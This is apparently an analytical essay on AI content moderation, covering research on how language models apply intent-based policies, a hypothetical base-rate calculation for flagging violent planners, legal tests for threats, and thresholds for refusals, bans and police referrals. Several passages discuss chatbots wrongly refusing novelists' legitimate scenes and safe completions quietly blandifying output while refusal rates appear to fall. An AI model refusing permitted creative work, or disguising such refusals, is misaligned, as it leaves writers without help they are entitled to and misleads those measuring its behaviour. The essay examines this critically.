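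Predicting the result of that weighing is harder for a novelist than looking up a rule. But OpenAI's rule on gore also requires judgment, because it depends on what counts as an "appropriate" context. The two companies probably treat the poisoning scene in much the same way, allowing the murder but not the recipe.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but finding out how models apply the rules takes experiments. OpenAI acknowledges that models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

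### When researchers left intent out

Social media companies wrote intent into their rules well before most detection software could take it into account. *The Unappreciated Role of Intent in Algorithmic Moderation of Social Media Content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2024) documents this gap. Meta, TikTok and Twitter (now X) all referred to intent in their policies on hateful or violent content. But intent is a state of mind and, as the paper puts it, "is not a feature of content itself", and detectors usually received only a short text.

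Wang and colleagues reviewed 42 English-language datasets that researchers built to train and test online abuse detectors. The people who label a dataset decide what a detector learns, so the instructions they are given matter a great deal.

- In 20 of the 42 datasets, the instructions mentioned intent.
- In 15, the labelers saw some context, such as the surrounding conversation or the user's profile.
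- In 14, they had to identify the target of the abuse.
- Only three datasets did all of these things.

Even 20 is a generous count, because it includes any dataset whose instructions or definitions contain the word "intent." A labeler who is told that hate speech is "intended" to demean people, but sees just one sentence by a stranger, has to guess what the stranger intended.

The detectors had the same problem. Of 168 papers on detection methods, only 16 used information about the user, and that was the most common kind of extra context. One detector flagged "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again" as a threat. In *Counterman*, the U.S. Supreme Court used almost the same joke as an example of a statement that ordinarily isn't a threat.

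The review covered hate speech and bullying on social media, and most of the detectors it examined are now obsolete. Wang and colleagues already noticed that GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, changed its labels sensibly when they supplied context, while four specialized detectors gave inconsistent answers and relied heavily on individual words. Current models interpret text much better than GPT-3.5. It remained unclear whether a model that can recognize intent will judge intent when asked to, or will base its judgment on how nasty the text seems.

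### Asking about one thing at a time

In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) gave four models the same texts under three separate policies. The first covered only wording and banned offensive or violent language that was severe, repeated or dominant. The second banned text whose author expressed or encouraged harmful behavior. The third banned only practical instructions for doing harm, so asking for instructions was acceptable.

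The texts came from four existing collections of online comments, posts and chatbot conversations. To get a correct answer for each policy, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.1, rate every text from 0 to 10 on six features, such as how much the author approves of the harm and whether the text contains step-by-step methods. They then used fixed formulas to convert the ratings into "safe" or "unsafe".

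The table's wording and intent columns show the share of unsafe news-site comments each model caught. The last column shows how often each model got both answers right on chatbot conversations, counting only texts for which the policies on intent and instructions required opposite answers.

| Model | Caught unsafe wording | Caught harmful intent | Right on both intent and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
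| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 25% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94% | 33% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 62% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83% | 52% | 15% |

Flipping a coin for each policy would score 25% in the last column. The models did worse because they often gave the same answer under both policies, as if both were about whether the text was bad.

One of the texts was the question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" Llama flagged it under the policy on instructions, although it contains none. The correct label under the intent policy was "unsafe", which is also debatable. A murderer might ask that question, but so might Nora for her novel, and a reader can't tell from the sentence alone which of them is asking.

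The models also flagged harmless idioms. At least one marked "Life is a bitch but every dog has its day" as unsafe under the wording policy, which expressly allowed mild and incidental language. Because of mistakes like this, the models judged wording in the news-site comments correctly only 57% to 63% of the time, even though they caught almost all the unsafe wording.

Gemini and GPT-5.2 had the opposite problem with intent. They classified more than 90% of the comments correctly, but so few expressed harmful intent that a model could miss most of those and still score well. They missed some hostile comments that contained no threatening words, such as one calling Somalis Canada's least successful immigrants and asking why anyone would want more of them.

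That comment is ugly, but the model probably did not make a mistake. The policy banned encouraging people to carry out harmful behavior, and the comment argued against admitting a group of immigrants. GPT-4.1 had rated the comment's approval of harm at 4, just above the cutoff of 3. Some of the apparent failures on intent may therefore be disputes about the label. On a sample that deliberately included many difficult cases, five human annotators agreed with one another about intent only 71% of the time on average. Their majority view matched the formula's label in 84% of cases.

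The poor results on pairs of policies are harder to dismiss, because the annotators' majority vote matched the formula 98% of the time on whether a text contained instructions. All four models are older than today's best ones, which may do better. But a developer shouldn't assume that a model applies a policy on intent just because the policy is in its prompt. The developer should give the model the same text under different policies and check that the answers change when they should.

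### Longer rules, fewer flags

More detailed instructions can help. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues hand-labeled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and asked several models to apply Bluesky's policy to them. The shortest version of the policy contained only a name and description for each forbidden category, 242 words in all. The full version ran to about 3,000 words and included the reasons for the rules, their scope and their exceptions.

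On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the detailed rules roughly halved the rate at which models flagged posts and brought their decisions closer to the human ones. When the rules forbade "graphic" content without saying what counted as graphic, the models tended to apply the term too broadly.

The best model still made many mistakes. The human labelers judged 27 of the 1,000 random posts unsafe. Gemini 3.5, with the full policy, caught about 18 of them and wrongly flagged about 15 others, so its precision was 55%. Bluesky's own system wrongly flagged no posts in this sample but caught only 12% of the unsafe ones.

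The improvement may not extend to threats, because the researchers took the detailed rules from the company whose software automates other labels, such as nudity and gore. Human moderators assign the "threat" label, and Bluesky doesn't publish the rules they follow.

Majumdar and colleagues also asked two models to cite the rules behind their decisions. When one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, the first tended to cite the definition of rudeness and the second the exceptions. A developer who writes an exception for fiction likewise risks that a model won't apply it, which would leave novelists unprotected. Some models may be unable to apply such exceptions. Llama Guard, a model built for safety screening, did far worse than the general model it came from, and it still did worse when given the full policy.

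The researchers also tried replacing the rules with examples of past decisions, much as judges in the United States and England reason from earlier cases. Gemini 3.5 did almost exactly as well this way, but at about three times the cost and time. A developer could do the same for fiction by showing a model past rulings on murder scenes and poison recipes. This would help most with hard cases like the thriller writer's, which are poorly described by a general rule.

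### Counting the scenes that never got written

Neither of the 2026 experiments involved asking a chatbot to write anything, so they can't show how often chatbots wrongly refuse novelists. The closest evidence is Llama's misjudgment of the question about getting away with murder. A company that put a filter like that in front of its chatbot would block a crime writer's research before the chatbot could respond.

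Safe completions make the problem harder to measure. A model trained only to comply or refuse either writes Nora's scene or turns her away, and a researcher can count the refusals. A model trained to give the safest helpful answer might instead have the brother-in-law feel unwell and leave early. Nora wouldn't get the murder she asked for, but the response wouldn't count as a refusal. A developer could therefore report a falling refusal rate while its model's violent scenes were getting blander.

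A better test would start with working novelists, who could supply scenes they need and say what each must contain. The developer would run every request several times, with and without the word "novel", and in more than one dialect because researchers have found dialect bias in language models. The novelists would then judge whether each answer gave them the scene they needed, without knowing which system wrote it. Safety reviewers would separately check the same answers for information that could help someone commit the crime. The developer needs both sets of judgments because the novelists could approve a scene that includes usable instructions for the crime, and the reviewers could approve a system that avoids writing about death at all.

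## Which legal tests a classifier can use, with a worked calculation

A court usually considers a threat because it frightened somebody, or a lyric because the police are already investigating a crime. A safety classifier reads messages from everyone who uses a service, nearly all of whom are harmless. This difference changes how useful each legal test is to a classifier, and a calculation shows by how much.

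### A thousand planners among a billion users

A hypothetical chatbot has one billion users, 1,000 of whom are planning serious violence. Its classifier flags 95% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations and keep 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones. Finally, the company keeps only users who have mentioned a target, a means and a time, which leaves 70% of the remaining planners and 5% of the remaining harmless users. None of these figures comes from a real service.

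| After this step | Planners left | Harmless users left | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| Classifier | 950 | About 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Human review | 855 | About 10,000 | 8% |
| Target, means and time | About 599 | About 500 | 54% |

Even with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, fewer than one flag in 1,000 is correct, because harmless users outnumber planners by almost a million to one. Only slightly more than half of the people in the final group are planners, and the company has missed about 400 others. The classifier missed 50 of them, the reviewers missed 95, and the last requirement excluded about 256.

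Real moderation data show a similar effect. Majumdar and colleagues tested four models on posts that Bluesky had already labeled, 84% of which human annotators judged unsafe. The models' precision was 87% or 88%. On random posts, 2.7% of which were unsafe, it ranged from 31% to 55%. The two sets also contained different kinds of posts, but the rarity of unsafe posts in the random set probably explains much of the drop.

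The calculation assumes that errors at each step are independent, so whatever fooled the classifier is no more likely than anything else to fool a reviewer. In practice, a convincing thriller may fool both. If reviewers kept 5% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 2,500 harmless users would pass the last step and final precision would fall from 54% to 19%. Correlation can also help, because the planners the classifier catches are probably the blatant ones, whom reviewers may recognize easily.

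The result is just as sensitive to the number of planners, which nobody knows. With 100 planners the final precision would be 11%, and with 10,000 it would be 92%. The calculation also counts each user once and assumes that planners don't change what they type after learning that the company monitors them.

### What the words convey, and what the writer knew

The U.S. Supreme Court separated these two questions in *Counterman*. The same separation works well for classifiers, because a company can often act on the first question without answering the second.

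The second question is much harder to automate. A classifier with a "recklessness" score will produce a number even without evidence of what the writer realized. Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests what could go wrong, since models asked separately about intent and about instructions often gave the same answer to both. It may also be unclear whose intent matters. Wang and colleagues point out that the people who created, posted and shared a text may each have had a different purpose. For example, a promotional account, not the rapper, posted the drill clip that Meta removed.

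A developer should therefore keep the two questions separate and let the system answer "unknown" to the second. The system should record specific evidence, such as a recipient repeatedly blocking the sender, and leave the conclusion to a person.

Neither question covers danger, since the 1,000 planners might never threaten anyone.

### Language models as reasonable readers

Of the legal ideas a classifier could use, language models seem best placed to supply a reader who knows the genre and the audience. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) begins with a television advertisement that jokingly offered a fighter jet for Pepsi points. A judge ruled that no reasonable person would have taken it as a real offer, but had no practical way to find out how the teenagers it was aimed at understood it.

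Arbel proposes asking a language model. Each session starts with no memory of the others, so a researcher can randomly vary one fact across thousands of sessions, as in an experiment on people. Arbel repeated three published studies this way, using nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Like the human participants, the models rated hidden fees as more enforceable than fair. They were better at identifying which facts matter to people than at estimating how much each fact matters. Arbel recommends using them as a reference point, not a final judge.

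That strength would be useful in a case like *Burger*. An operator could give the model the conversation from the virtual church twice, once as a stranger would see it and once with an account of what regular visitors know. If the verdict changed, the operator would know to check that account with real players before acting.

Other research gives reasons for caution. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared 26 models' answers to 25 questions about reasonable amounts with answers from a survey of 500 people. The models' answers were usually within the human range but varied much less. When asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home, most models answered 24 hours. When asked how long the government could detain an immigrant before deportation, people gave a median answer of 10 days and models gave a median of 90. Ninety days is a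 standard period in US immigration law, so the models may have recalled a rule instead of imagining an ordinary person's view.

Across all the questions, the models' answers were closer to those of white, male, older and more educated people. None of the questions concerned threats, so the pattern may not carry over. If it does, a model's default interpretation of a drill song would poorly represent how the song's audience understands it. The model's uniform answers would also hide disagreement within that audience, and an operator would want to know if, say, 30% of listeners heard a threat.

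A more basic problem is that a private chat has no audience. A simulated reader can estimate how a reviewer would react to the messages, but that estimate is not evidence of what the user expected anyone to think.

### How far rewording changes the verdict

A model's answer is less credible if it changes when the question is reworded. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes, phrasing the question about each in nine ways. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same answer every time. The test was harsh, because some wordings contained double negatives that confuse people too. The models were also old, with GPT-4 the strongest. With the best wording and a cutoff chosen using the human answers, GPT-4's output matched the majority of people in 83% of the disputes, compared with 61% for always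 answering "covered".

Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone with a stake in the result rewrites the question until the model gives the answer they want. A safety team could do this without meaning to, by revising its prompt only when the model's answer contradicts the team's suspicions. The team should settle the wording before it looks at the case.

Newer models are steadier. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, found that five models kept the same verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of reworded moral dilemmas, although ten pairs is a small sample. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked models to judge the conduct of AI agents under policies that were reworded or reordered but kept the same meaning. For four small models, this changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the changes that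 came from rerunning the test. The larger GPT-5.6-sol showed no extra changes. In three of the four small models, the most disruptive edit was moving the exceptions into a separate section at the front. A developer who moves an exception for fiction to a different part of the policy should therefore retest it.

Retelling the facts changes a model's verdict more often than rewording them does. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models, none of them still current, on 2,939 personal disputes from Reddit. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, which was within the models' ordinary inconsistency. Retelling the dispute from a different point of view changed 24.3%, although the underlying conflict stayed the same. *Framing Matters* (2026) reports that value-laden retellings changed decisions about 21 percentage points more often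 than plain paraphrases did, while retellings that were only more vivid changed them no more often than paraphrases.

If a user is writing a revenge novel, a summary saying that the user "keeps returning to revenge" could thus lead to a different verdict than the chapters themselves would, so the model should read the original conversation.

Training can make a classifier more consistent. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) studied six small models built to screen chatbots' answers. One model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. Training the models to score paraphrases alike reduced this variation by about 58%. But a simpler version of the training, which used the average score as its target, made scores more consistent partly by pushing everything toward "safe", and it made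 the models less accurate. A developer therefore has to measure accuracy and consistency separately.

### Why twelve models are not a jury

One remedy is to let several models vote, but this works well only if they make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies built them.

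*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger pattern. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but that answer often lost the vote.

These questions had right answers, so the results may not apply to judgments about tone. But they are a strong reason not to assume that a second model could replace the human reviewers in the calculation with the same error rates. If the second model repeated half of the first one's mistakes, 500,000 harmless users would still be flagged after review, instead of 10,000. People drawn at random from the real audience would be a better check, and the company needs them only for a sample of cases.

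### A link to the real world

A safety team can't apply New Jersey's nexus test directly because it has no past crime to compare the words with, but it could look for links between the words and the user's present life. *Art and Evidence* (2026), by Giovanni Campbell, a trial judge in Philadelphia, and Arlo Blaisus, is a useful starting point. It lists questions for judges to ask about rap lyrics, including who created them, when and in what context, what they mean to the writer, and how closely they resemble the alleged crime.

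A reviewer reading a chat could ask similar questions. Is the person in the story real, and does the user know them? Outside the story, has the user mentioned buying the weapon? Did the user or the chatbot introduce the date? Reviewers can often check the answers, and they can ask the same questions every time. By contrast, Campbell and Blaisus find that some judges analyze lyrics thoroughly and others barely at all.

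The argument against a strict nexus requirement is that it loses about 256 planners (last row of the calculation). Some of them haven't chosen a date yet, and others have chosen one but haven't told the chatbot. A link to a real place can also mislead, since novelists often use real towns.

So a company should give a specific link heavy weight before taking a serious step, but the lack of one shouldn't stop a reviewer from reading further. Campbell and Blaisus make a related argument that lawmakers should guide judges through each case instead of excluding whole categories of art. An operator would make the mistake they describe if it exempted all lyrics from its classifier, and the opposite mistake if it flagged every lyric about killing.

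### Violent taste and violent history

The case for applying the bar on inferring character to classifiers is strongest when the only evidence is what someone likes to write. Millions of people enjoy violent stories. If one user in a million is planning violence, a taste for such stories would have to be enormously more common among planners than among other users to be useful evidence about any one writer.

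It might also be easier to enforce the bar on a model than on a jury. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found that irrelevant emotional stories barely moved models' decisions under explicit rules. By contrast, an analysis of 48 studies found that inadmissible evidence still sways jurors who are told to disregard it. The finding about models applies to one type of content, and the results on retelling show that framing can still affect them. But a developer can also delete the old stories from the input and run the classifier again, which no judge can do with a jury. If the score falls sharply, it depended mostly on the stories.

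The argument against a complete bar is that some history helps predict violence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes an invented murder case in which a witness says that the suspect had repeatedly threatened the victim. Those threats were the suspect's own words to a real person, the same target, so they are much more informative than a murder ballad. A company can reasonably use earlier threats, or evidence that a user stalked someone, while excluding fiction, musical taste and dialect. Even then, it should consider whether the history is recent and connected to the present concern.

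### How sure is sure enough?

The law only loosely follows the principle that heavier consequences require stronger proof. Ross notes in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that criminal law uses the same standard of guilt for war crimes and petty theft. That standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt, is often put at a probability of about 90% or 95%, according to *The Reasonable and the Relevant*. The philosopher Larry Laudan has suggested only 56% to 67% for violent crimes, because acquitting violent offenders is so harmful.

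A simple rule makes the disagreement explicit. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *H* the harm of acting against a harmless person, and *L* the loss from failing to act against a dangerous one. If the company acts, it risks harming a harmless person, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *H*. If it doesn't act, the expected cost is *p* × *L*. Acting is better when:

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

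Adding *p* × *H* to both sides gives *p* × (*H* + *L*) > *H*, so the company should act when:

***p* > *H* / (*H* + *L*)**

The 18th-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means *H* is ten times *L*, the threshold is 10/11, or 91%. *Burden of Proof*, a Yale Law Journal article, objects to starting from such ratios. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient considers how likely the disease is, how much treatment would help a sick person and how much it would hurt a healthy one. A safety team should do the same, so *L* should include only the loss that the action would have prevented.

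### Refusing, banning and calling the police

To apply the rule, we count a novelist's annoyance at not getting a poison dose as 1 unit of harm and a killing as one million. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

| Action | Harm if the user is harmless (*H*) | If the user is a planner, it prevents a killing | Loss from not acting (*L*) | Act when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
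| Withhold the dose | 1 | 1 time in 100 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Permanent ban | 1,000 | 1 time in 500 | 2,000 | 33% |
| Referral that leads to a police visit | 10,000 | 1 time in 10 | 100,000 | 9% |
| Referral that leads to jail | 200,000 | 1 time in 5 | 200,000 | 50% |

If five of the 10,000 people who ask for Nora's poisoning scene are real poisoners, *p* is 0.05%. That is above 0.01%, so the chatbot should withhold the dose from everyone. Withholding the rest of the scene would prevent no harm, so *L* is close to zero and the chatbot should write that part.

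In this example, a ban needs more evidence than a police visit, even though it is the milder step, because it does little to stop someone planning violence. That person can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. The threshold depends on the ratio of harm to benefit, so a more severe action doesn't automatically require more evidence.

The company can't choose how the police respond. If one referral in ten led to jail and the rest to a visit, the combined threshold would be about 21%. Users who had only passed human review, with a precision of 8%, would be below that threshold. The final group, at 54%, would be well above it, but would fall below it if correlated errors cut the group's precision to 19%. A company therefore needs to measure its reviewers' errors before it can justify its referrals. It can lower the threshold fairly by sending police the full conversation and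 asking for a welfare check.

The 9% threshold for a visit is uncomfortably low, because at just over 9%, police would visit about ten harmless people for each planner. The figure for *H* may be far too low once we count the people who stop confiding in chatbots, or the chance that an armed visit goes badly. If *H* were five times higher, the threshold would be 33%. The company should also leave its own legal bills out of both figures, since lawsuits over missed killers would inflate *L*.

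Some legal philosophers would object that a percentage can't prove anything about an individual. If 54% of a group are planners, that alone doesn't show which of them are. This objection is persuasive against declaring a user guilty but weaker against asking someone to investigate, since the investigation is how we find out which users are planners.

### A hearing, and when to hold it

A model has to settle on one meaning of a contested word such as "incitement", often without showing that other readings exist. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, observe that courts and other institutions also settle meanings, but through recognizable procedures, with reasons, identifiable authors and a way to appeal. A hearing on a ban would provide some of these safeguards, as well as facts that the classifier lacked, such as the earlier chapters of a novel.

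Hearings would be manageable for a service with a billion users if they came after human review, when about 10,900 users remain in the calculation, or after the last step, when about 1,100 remain. The usual objection is scale, and a company couldn't hold a million hearings. But it could show each remaining user the messages that caused concern, ask for an explanation and have someone who did not make the first decision rule on it.

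Warning someone who is really planning violence is a more serious problem, because he may lie, move to another service or act sooner. In similar emergencies, courts can issue some temporary orders before hearing from the other side. A company could suspend an account immediately and hold the hearing before making the ban permanent. It usually can't consult the user before an urgent referral to police, but it can reconsider the ban if they find nothing. Liars will exploit any hearing, so reviewers should give more weight to explanations they can check.

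### Prevention, and private companies

The law of threats mostly punishes people for what they have done, while a safety team tries to prevent what someone might do, which is a good reason not to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt before showing a user a crisis line. But courts also make forecasts when they issue restraining orders or sentence someone like James Broadnax. Prevention also makes the problem of rarity worse, because a classifier screens a billion people, nearly all of whom will never commit a crime, while a prosecutor starts with a crime that has already happened. And losing an account or spending a night in jail harms a user just as much if the company calls it prevention rather than punishment.

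The First Amendment doesn't bind private companies, so a chatbot may decline to write a threatening verse that no court could punish. But the reasons for the legal tests apply no matter who decides. People misread jokes and songs at companies as they do in court, and users who fear being misread will stop writing things they have a right to say. Once a company calls the police, the government is also involved, and officers can search or arrest a user based partly on the company's interpretation, which no judge has examined.
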